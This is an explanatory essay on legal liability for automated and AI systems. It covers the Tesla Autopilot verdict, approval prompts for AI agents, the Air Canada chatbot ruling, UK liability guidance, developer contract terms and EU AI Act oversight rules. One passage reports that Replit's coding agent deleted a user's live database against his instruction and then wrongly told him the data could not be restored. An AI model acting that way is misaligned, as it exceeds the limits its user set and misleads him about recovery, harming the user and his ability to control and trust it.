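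Tesla pointed out that the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, and argued that its monitoring system therefore did not cause the crash. The same fact could count against the design, because the sensor registered McGee's hands even while he was looking at the floor. A camera facing the driver might have detected where he was looking, but Tesla replied that only four cars on the market had one.

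Tesla told drivers in the manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road. Cadillac's Super Cruise prevented this kind of use with geofencing, which restricts a feature to approved locations. According to Tesla, of the more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only one Cadillac had geofencing, which that car needed because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. That comparison is a good answer to any claim that geofencing was standard practice, but a weaker one to the claim that Tesla could have done more, since the company had already decided which roads were unsuitable.

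The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, later called the name "Autopilot" misleading because it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control". In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs who had earlier written about the *Vincennes* display, conceded that she had no study showing that the name confused users.

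McGee's testimony was probably more useful. He knew the car was not self-driving, but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. People can accept that they are in charge and still expect the system to catch their mistakes.

On-screen messages told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over. Bloom considered these closer to instructions than warnings because they did not mention the risk of injury or death. The manual clearly mentioned that risk, but McGee had not read it, which usually defeats a failure-to-warn claim in Florida. Bloom still let the jury decide whether Tesla had made the warnings too hard to find by providing the manual only in electronic form.

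### Why the jury could blame both

Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign, and that McGee could have been distracted by his phone in any car. But Bloom applied a "substantial factor" test like the one in K.G.M.'s case, which allows for more than one cause. McGee's inattention was clearly a substantial factor, and Tesla's design could also be one if a better design would probably have kept his eyes on the road.

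The jury had to decide whether Tesla's conduct probably contributed to the crash before it could divide the blame. It assigned 67% to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. The 33% is Tesla's share of responsibility, not the jury's estimate of the chance that Autopilot contributed. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*, jurors faulted the technology for letting McGee take his eyes off the road and for failing to warn him that the road was ending.

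McGee had far more control than most of the operators Elish describes as moral crumple zones, and it was reasonable for him to bear most of the blame. The verdict shows that a company can still be liable when its user has admitted fault.

But the outcome depends heavily on who gets hurt. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing, so Tesla might have paid nothing for the same design if McGee had been the injured plaintiff.

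### The damages and the appeal

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, with $59 million for Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owes 33% of that, or about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million before the verdict, Fortune (2025) reports.

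Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which listed the case as pending, joined other business groups in filing a brief that opposed a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. That limit would be $387 million if the court uses the full $129 million compensatory award, high enough to allow the $200 million punitive award, but only about $128 million if it uses Tesla's share. The jury's decision to blame mainly McGee could therefore reduce Tesla's punitive damages as well as its share of the compensation. Tesla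 argues that the US Constitution requires a further cut, to about $43 million.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to any punitive damages, stressing that the jury found McGee primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, and the driver's recklessness does not change that. Tesla has a stronger argument in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), where a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on what Tesla calls a materially identical record. If the Eleventh Circuit follows *Banner*, it could remove the $200 million punitive award and leave the finding of fault in place.

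Tesla also says that driver-assistance features may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that verdicts like this one will discourage carmakers from introducing them. That objection is most persuasive for braking, where the plaintiffs never identified a car that would have stopped. It is less persuasive for the strikeouts, because a longer suspension would have affected only drivers who kept ignoring reminders.

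### The 2023 recall

In December 2023, more than four years after the crash, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because of concerns about Autopilot. An over-the-air software update made visual alerts more prominent, simplified how drivers switched Autosteer on and off, and added checks when they used it away from highways. It also introduced suspensions for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, a measure similar to Moore's proposal.

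NHTSA's investigation had found that Autopilot's controls on use were too weak for how much it controlled the car. Drivers found the system easy to switch on and felt confident in it, but it did too little to keep them engaged. The recall changed the interface to address this, but Tesla still did not geofence Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate. It noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. It also informed Tesla of 20 crashes since the recall, 14 of which involved frontal collisions or drivers disengaging the system by accident. Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show whether the update reduced the danger. Determining that would require comparing crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on before and after the update.

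### Agents that ask permission

An AI agent uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, for example by running code, sending email or buying something online. Many agents ask the user to approve certain actions before taking them. The user then has a job like McGee's, with long periods in which nothing goes wrong followed by a moment when paying attention matters a great deal.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. This figure doesn't measure how many they approved without checking. Careful users would also approve about 93% of requests if 93% were sensible. A better test would be to insert simulated harmful requests into people's ordinary work and count how many they approved.

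An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They may have switched from supervising each step to watching for signs of trouble. That could be a sensible use of their time, but they could also step in too late to prevent an action that takes a second and can't be undone.

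A company whose AI agent asks users to approve every action can expect them to check very little of what they approve. Suppose a programmer sees 100 approval prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Checking each for 30 seconds would take 50 minutes a day and turn up one dangerous request every ten working days, on average. Most people would probably start clicking faster.

An agent can also cause damage without asking for permission. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his approval, but it deleted his live database, including records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

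Lemkin's instruction was only text in a conversation, so it worked only if the model followed it. Nothing in the app stopped the agent from reaching the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company said it would make two changes to the product around the model. It would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and it would add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

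### Six patterns and the case for regulating them

A regulator could require some of the controls around an agent. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 publicly available agent systems and identified six interface patterns that a law could target.

| Pattern | What the user gets | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step record of the agent's work | The stated reasoning may not match what produced the action |
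| Control transfer | Ways to stop the agent or take over | An action may be half finished |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive sites, such as a bank's | The user may watch without paying attention |
| Custom rules | A say in when the agent must ask | The agent may misapply vague rules or nudge the user to approve |
| Editable memory | A way to inspect, correct or delete stored details | The company may bury it in a settings menu |
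| Visible sandbox | A view of the isolated area where the agent works, and whether it is still secure | A poor measure may make a broken sandbox look safe |

Their main argument is that a rule about the interface can force changes to the system behind it. If the law requires an agent to have a stop button, the agent must be able to stop, just as an unsubscribe button is useless unless the sender's system removes the address. Laws already require one-click unsubscribe buttons in marketing emails and screens that people with disabilities can use. Regulation would also prevent companies from removing a control because it was inconvenient or because users clicked more without it.

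Feng and colleagues would begin with controls that companies have little commercial reason to provide. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few show whether a sandbox is still secure. Feng and colleagues also want outside evaluators to check that required controls work. That seems essential, since a company could comply with a badly written rule by adding a button that does nothing useful.

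The study describes what interfaces contain and does not test whether any of the six patterns makes people better supervisors. Feng and colleagues recommend such tests before regulators act. They also compare watch mode with Tesla's rule that drivers keep their hands on the wheel, which doesn't guarantee attention. Laws that require human oversight, including the EU AI Act, have the same problem. Editable memory and a secure sandbox may be more reliable than watch mode because they don't depend on someone being alert at the right moment.

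### What a click on "approve" transfers

A company can reasonably argue that the person who clicks "approve" should be accountable for the result. The user knows the purpose of the task and can refuse. An agent's developer can't tell whether a folder contains rubbish or the only copy of someone's accounts. If companies had to pay for every approved action that turned out badly, they might make agents ask for approval even more often or refuse useful work.

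This argument assumes that the user knew what was at stake. Clicking "approve" could lead to the same deletion whether the prompt reads "Run cleanup script?" or "Permanently delete 1,200 customer records from the live database? There is no backup." A user who approves the second prompt has accepted the risk, but one who approves the first has only agreed to a tidy-up. The company that wrote the first prompt chose not to mention the customer records or the lack of a backup.

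*Benavides* partly supports this reply. McGee had to accept Autosteer's limitations on the touchscreen before first using it, and the jury still assigned a third of the fault to Tesla. Bloom's distinction between instructions and warnings would also fit a vague prompt, which tells the user to make a decision without mentioning the danger. But her ruling applied Florida law to a car, and other courts don't have to extend it to software.

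The user's expertise matters too. Florida law doesn't require a warning about a danger the user already knows. A professional programmer who approves a command that plainly deletes a database would find it hard to blame the prompt. An office worker may not understand the same command, and a company that sells the agent to office workers should expect that.

Companies can also learn how people use their prompts. Tesla's logs recorded McGee's 23 strikeouts. An agent's logs could show that a user had approved 500 requests in a row, each in under a second. A company with that record would struggle to argue that it believed the user was reading them. It could ask less often about harmless actions and require more than a click, such as typing the name of the database, before irreversible ones.

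If a user approves the deletion of their own data and a jury finds them 67% responsible, they would recover nothing in most states, as a driver would. Any of their customers who were also harmed would be in the position of Leon and Angulo and could still claim against the company. But many US courts refuse product liability claims for purely financial losses, so businesses that lose data may have to rely on their contracts.

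### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Those three verbs cover every role in the foraging case, from the model developer to the customer. In a case like Lemkin's, Replit could not defend itself in a California court by arguing that its agent deleted the database on its own.

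The law does not make any of these parties automatically liable. The injured person must prove their claim, and defendants can argue that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that someone else was at fault. For example, a model developer could blame the company that gave an agent access to a live database, and that company could blame the user who approved the command.

AB 316 therefore does little about the defence Tesla used. Tesla argued that McGee was in charge, never that the car had acted autonomously. A company whose agent asks for approval can still make the same argument about the person who approved the action.

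## Air Canada's chatbot: the business that puts it in front of customers

In a British Columbia case, a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer the wrong refund rules. Air Canada came close to arguing that the chatbot had acted on its own, an argument that AB 316 bars companies from making in California. The customer won only C$812, but the case clearly shows how a business can become responsible for an answer by putting it on its own site.

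### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died or is about to. The chatbot replied that anyone who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

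This was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, which explained that Air Canada did not accept such requests after the trip. Moffatt bought a ticket out, then a ticket home, and applied for the refund the day before flying back. Air Canada refused to pay. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

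Moffatt brought a small claim without a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false or misleading statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer |
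| The statement was untrue or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page |
| Air Canada was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

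Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. Air Canada produced no evidence of that fare, so Rivers accepted the figure of about $380 each way that an agent had given Moffatt by phone. The damages should be $670.88 based on the fares and taxes in the decision, so two addition errors apparently cost Moffatt $20.

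### Why Moffatt did not have to check

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was, in his words rather than the airline's, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The argument would have been weak even if an employee had given the information, since companies are commonly liable for what their staff tell customers. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page.

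Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. His answer also fits how people use websites, since someone who already has a specific answer has little reason to open a link, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened one. Moffatt did phone the airline that day to ask about the discount, but there was no evidence that the agent mentioned the rule about completed trips.

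The result depended on where the answer appeared. Whoever wrote the software, Air Canada chose to put the chatbot on its own site, under its own name, where customers naturally assume that the airline knows its refund rules. If a general-purpose chatbot with no connection to Air Canada had given the same answer, Moffatt would have had good reason to confirm it with the airline, and Air Canada would probably have owed nothing.

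Reliance still has to be reasonable, so a customer who believed a chatbot's promise of free flights for life would probably lose. Air Canada also gave Rivers no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been following a script. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

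On a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) called *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. That seems fair on the question of care, because Rivers found the airline careless without any evidence of how it had tested the chatbot. No software supplier took part in the case, so he did not have to divide the loss between the airline and a supplier.

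### The UK statement on AI harms

English courts have not yet decided whether an AI can make a statement on behalf of a person or company, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) points out. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group with government support, published its view of how courts should approach such questions. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only harm that nobody intended. The statement is not law, but courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier ones, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafters.

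The taskforce agrees with Rivers that an AI can't be responsible for itself. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary, explains that a claim for negligent misstatement needs a person or company that made, authorised or adopted the false statement. The taskforce thinks developers of models and applications are unlikely to count as making statements to a chatbot's users. A court would probably look instead at the company using the chatbot, for example in customer service.

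A business's responsibility for its chatbot's statements depends on whether it presents the chatbot as speaking for it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the taskforce expects that a court would probably attribute a chatbot's statements to a business that represents its website's contents as authorised. Air Canada would have struggled to avoid responsibility under that reasoning.

Moffatt might have found it harder to prove negligence in England. The taskforce suggests looking for careless decisions in design, testing and deployment, as well as examining the wrong answer. A thoroughly tested airline chatbot might still give wrong refund advice once in every 10,000 conversations. Over a million conversations, 100 customers would get wrong advice, and perhaps none of them could show that the airline had been careless. An airline that learned of the error and left the chatbot unchanged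 would be in a much worse legal position, and might even face a claim for deceit, which can cover recklessness about the truth.

For other kinds of harm, a developer's liability depends partly on how specialised its product is. The developer of a tool that reads medical scans may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. Such a duty is unlikely for a general-purpose model's developer when the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

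In the foraging case, Company A would be exposed to liability because it built a narrow application. Company M could not defend itself by arguing that its model is general-purpose, because it trained the model to recognise plants and could easily foresee that someone would eat one. The warning in the model's output would still help Company M show that it had taken care.

The taskforce also suggests that an application developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates to reduce risks. A&O Shearman notes that this seems to penalise companies for improving safety. But a company that withholds an update makes harm more likely, and if a court finds it owed a duty anyway, withholding the update could count against it.

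Some deployers can't delegate their duty to a supplier. An NHS trust using a faulty diagnostic tool could be liable to a patient even if it had taken every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* adds that the trust's contract with the developer might limit or prevent that claim.

### What model developers require and what they cover

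Model developers' standard terms leave most of the checking to the businesses that build on their models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to decide whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. Customers must also tell their users not to rely on factual claims without checking them independently. That clause does not specify where the notice must appear or how prominent it must be.

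OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement made customers "solely responsible" for their use of outputs and for evaluating accuracy. The table entries marked "2025" describe that edition. A newer one took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company terms.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise that outputs are accurate | None | None (2025) |
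| Claims against the customer that the developer covers | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Claims against the developer that the customer covers | Those related to inputs, customer data or certain forbidden uses | Those related to the customer's application or content, or to a breach of the agreement (2025) |
| Limit on what either owes the other | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | 12 months' payments, with exceptions such as gross negligence and indemnities (2025) |

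An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. A developer's indemnity might require it to pay the damages if an airline's chatbot reproduced a copyrighted song, but it would not apply if the chatbot gave the wrong refund rules. One reason to treat copyright differently is that the airline can't inspect the training data. But the airline can't inspect the model's weights either, so the same reasoning would support covering some factual errors.

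OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw the intellectual property indemnity if the customer ignored or disabled relevant citation, filtering or safety features, or modified the output. A developer could offer to share the cost of injuries if the customer meets similar conditions, such as displaying the model's warnings. Company A would not qualify because it deleted the warning.

OpenAI also sets rules for particular uses. Businesses that create synthetic voices from text prompts must disclose that the speech is AI-generated. Users of its agents must oversee them in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. OpenAI says its services are "not intended" for diagnosing or treating any health condition, but it sells a product called ChatGPT for Healthcare and tells that product's users to verify the information and use their own judgement. A clinic could use the product for paperwork,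 but its name may lead staff to expect more, as critics said of the name "Autopilot".

Responsibility is less obvious when one company's chatbot appears inside another's app. Businesses can set up their own agents in ChatGPT, and OpenAI warns users to use only those they "know and trust". By the taskforce's reasoning, the business that the agent represents would be responsible. Yet a user might reasonably assume that OpenAI had checked an agent inside its own app, and few people will read the service terms to find out whether it had.

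### Who pays in the end

Suppose an airline pays $50,000 a year for a model and builds a chatbot that misleads 10,000 passengers, who lose $650 each. The passengers could claim $6.5 million from the airline. Even if the airline proved that the developer had broken their contract, a cap on the developer's liability of 12 months' fees would limit the airline's recovery to $50,000, less than 1% of the loss. A&O Shearman calls this position the "squeezed middle", because a business can owe its customers more than it can recover from its supplier.

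If passengers sued the developer instead, the airline might still have to pay. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, the business customer covers claims related to its own application. The indemnity customers owe Anthropic looks narrower, but it includes claims related to inputs, and almost every chatbot answer is a response to an input.

These contracts generally bind only the companies that agreed to them, so an airline can't sign away its passengers' right to sue the developer. Where joint and several liability lets an injured person collect everything from one company, the contract can determine whether the other must repay it. But if Company M had to compensate the poisoned customer and Company A was bankrupt, an indemnity from Company A would not get Company M its money back.

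The terms can still affect an outsider's case indirectly. A developer that required its customers to display warnings could cite that requirement as evidence that it took reasonable care. The evidence would be less convincing if the developer knew that customers routinely ignored the requirement.

### When a disclaimer protects the business

Air Canada tried to rely on its tariff, which contains its terms for passengers, but never gave Rivers the relevant part. He therefore did not decide whether a suitable term could have protected the airline.

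A court in England may be less likely to treat a chatbot's answer as the business's own statement if the business clearly notifies users that the answer is AI-generated and that nobody has reviewed it. The business could still be liable for implying that it had tested the chatbot properly. Shoosmiths recommends also warning users that the output may be inaccurate.

Such a notice is more convincing on a general research tool than on an airline's help page, where the company invites questions about its own rules. Telling Moffatt to check the answer independently would have helped little if the only places to check were other parts of Air Canada. A better notice would have appeared beside the answer and told customers that the bereavement page took priority.

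A general disclaimer may also fail when the chatbot gives detailed advice. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* compares the chatbot to a human adviser who charges for detailed legal or medical advice, and says it would be odd if a general disclaimer could remove her duty entirely. In Singapore, a business can exclude liability for its own negligence only if the term is reasonable. Singapore Law Watch's *Chatbot glitches* argues that a standard disclaimer of AI errors is unlikely to be reasonable, though its argument relies partly on what courts have said about lawyers who failed to check AI output.

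UK law is stricter about physical harm. A business can't use a term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. If Company A was negligent in deleting the warning about poisonous plants, its terms of use would not remove its liability. A prominent warning beside the green tick could have helped A show that it had taken reasonable care, even though experiments suggest that many users would have ignored it.

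## The EU AI Act: disclosure, human oversight and the supply chain

Jake Moffatt and the families suing OpenAI went to court after the harm had happened. The EU AI Act sets rules for putting an AI product on the market, and regulators can fine a company that breaks them even if nobody has been harmed. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they offer AI systems there or if people there use the output.

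The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Some high-risk systems have a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam marking or credit scoring. Others are products, such as lifts, that already need an outside safety assessment, or safety components of such products. Chatbots, image generators and a few other systems need notices or labels whether or not they are high-risk. Most other systems are subject to few AI-specific duties.

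In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. Technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, according to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The table lists the new dates, taken from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*, beside the rules that already apply.

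| Rule | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Information for companies that build on general-purpose models (Article 53) | Model developers | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| AI notices and deepfake labels (Article 50) | Providers or deployers, depending on the rule | 2 August 2026 |
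| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content (Article 50) | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| Instructions, oversight and supply-chain duties for Annex III uses (Articles 13, 14, 25 and 26) | Providers, deployers and suppliers | 2 December 2027 |
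| The same duties for AI in regulated products | Providers, deployers and suppliers | 2 August 2028 |

These duties will generally not apply to a high-risk system that is on the market before its deadline unless its design later changes significantly. That gives a company a reason to launch early and then leave a poor interface unchanged.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1), reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires the provider of an AI system intended to interact directly with people to design it so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and launches it under its own name. An airline that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own name is therefore the provider. If the airline subscribes to a vendor's ready-made chatbot, the vendor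 is the provider and the airline has no duty under Article 50(1).

This could cause trouble if the airline covers the vendor's notice with its own logo. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) that a company that modifies an existing generative system and launches it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. But the Commission's example involves new training data, so it is unclear whether hiding a banner would be enough to make the airline a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved the guidelines in July and had posted translations by 5 November on its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

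The disclosure duty covers two-way exchanges, including a single question followed by a single answer. It doesn't cover simple rule-based replies, translation tools or route planners that answer once. If Air Canada's chatbot was following a script, a similar one in the EU might not need a notice, even though its wrong answer would cost the customer just as much.

Providers can also omit the notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The European Commission wants to limit this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant sold only to professional developers or a diagnostic tool for properly trained health professionals could qualify. A chatbot on a public help page would not, because a provider can't rely on the general public knowing that chatbots exist and must allow for children, elderly people and others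 who may find the AI harder to recognise.

Under Article 50(5), the notice must be clear and distinguishable, and it must appear no later than the first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, and neither is the word "assistant" or a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models). The Commission thinks one prominent notice at the start is usually sufficient, but it expects reminders in riskier settings, such as companion chatbots, health advice and long conversations with someone in distress.

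The Commission also expects a system to identify itself when a user asks what it is or seems confused about it. Characters that contradict the app's disclaimer, as in *Garcia*, would not meet this expectation, so the disclosure rule can oblige the provider to change the model or the system prompt as well as the interface.

AI agents have to disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. The Commission adds that an agent should identify itself to its own user again at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. A programmer would then know that an AI was asking to run a command, but not that the command would delete 1,200 customer records.

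### Marks and labels on content

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, for example with a watermark or metadata. They must also provide a way to detect the mark. The exceptions include one for standard editing. The mark does not show whether the content is accurate. The content may also travel far from the system that made it, and a person looking at it may never see the mark.

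The Commission excludes single words, interface labels and icon-sized graphics from this duty, so the plant's name and the green tick would need no mark. Company M's full sentence, with its percentage and its warning, might need one if the app displayed it, although Company A could argue that it was only a caption. The exclusion makes sense for a rule aimed at deception and misinformation, since people are unlikely to use a green tick to spread fake news. But it means a company can have fewer duties if its app shows less of the model's answer.

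The next two paragraphs of Article 50 apply to deployers. Under Article 50(3), an organisation that uses AI to recognise emotions or categorise people from biometric data must tell the people exposed to the system. A call centre that analyses callers' voices for anger would have to tell them so. It would not have to explain why, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

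Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that could pass as authentic. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, so a spell-check doesn't count as review.

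If the shop chain publishes an AI-written guide to edible mushrooms on its website, it must either label the guide as AI-written or have a knowledgeable person check it and take responsibility for publishing it. The rule applies because the Commission counts consumer safety as a matter of public interest. The shop has no similar incentive to have an expert check the app's verdict on a mushroom that a customer is holding.

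A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to meet the marking and labelling duties. The Commission announced it in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) and later judged it adequate, so a company that signs and follows it can expect simpler supervision. The code doesn't cover Article 50(1), so providers must decide what a chatbot's notice should look like, with help from the guidelines.

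Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so if Company A had a turnover of €2 million, it could be fined at most €60,000.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It would therefore oversee ChatGPT, while a national authority would oversee an app that another company built on OpenAI's model.

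### What an AI notice can't tell the user

The European Commission says the chatbot notice is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid overreliance and adjust how much they trust the system. The notice can help someone who would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a nurse, or who might send money to a fictitious person. It is much less useful to someone who already knows the adviser is an AI and is deciding whether to follow its advice.

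Suppose two plant identification apps carry the same AI notice, but out of every 1,000 plants marked with a tick, the first app gets 10 wrong and the second gets 280 wrong. A user who trusts both apps a little less because of the notice will reject some good advice from the first and still accept a lot of bad advice from the second. To treat them differently, the user needs to know each app's error rate, or at least the app's confidence in each identification.

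The experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues is consistent with this, since a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. But people who sign up for a study about a chatbot probably know what they are talking to. The result provides little evidence about how a banner would affect people who mistake an AI for a human, and they have the most to gain from Article 50(1).

Moffatt's case shows the limits of the notice more clearly, because an "AI" label would have done little to weaken the assumption that Air Canada's website stated the airline's rules correctly.

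### The high-risk rules on overreliance

The Act addresses this problem more directly, but only for high-risk systems. Suppose a hospital's emergency department used a version of Company A's app to decide how urgently to treat people who had eaten wild plants. Annex III lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. From December 2027, a newly launched triage app would face requirements that the foraging app does not, even if both had the same model and the same green tick.

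Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, Company A would have to give the hospital instructions that cover the accuracy found in testing, known circumstances that could reduce it, and risks from foreseeable misuse. Where applicable, the instructions must also include what the hospital needs to interpret the output. For example, Company A might have to explain that the app makes more mistakes with photographs of half-eaten leaves. But these instructions go to the hospital, and a nurse who only sees the screen may never read them.

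The European Commission's *Article 14* covers the screen by requiring providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Company A would struggle to show that a nurse could correctly interpret a green tick that concealed a 28% chance that the plant was not edible.

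Article 14 also requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that this is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and argue that its causes do not match the way the Act divides duties between providers and deployers. In the triage example, Company A chooses the tick, but the hospital decides whether a nurse has 30 seconds or five minutes for each patient. Both choices affect how often the nurse follows a wrong tick.

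Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, because a nurse can know about the bias and still follow the tick on a busy night. People in the disclaimer experiments likewise often read a warning and carried on. Counting how many simulated errors nurses catch would give better evidence of whether oversight works, as it would for approval prompts. Article 14 doesn't expressly require such a test or set a pass mark, though technical standards could add both.

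Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, leave suitable ones for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Company A might therefore prefer not to redesign its screen and instead recommend staff training, which the hospital would pay for. The duty to include appropriate interface tools limits that option, but it is unclear by how much.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that using the app as instructed creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the app records how long staff look at each result, those logs could show that a nurse accepts results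 too quickly to have checked them, which would be a reason to change the screen or the nurse's workload.

The hospital must tell patients that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. This notice again discloses only that AI is involved. The builder gives the hospital the system's accuracy figures, but the Act does not require the hospital to pass them on to patients with the notice.

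Human oversight may fail even if everyone complies. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic research institute ZEW, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". He notes that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't see how the system reached them.

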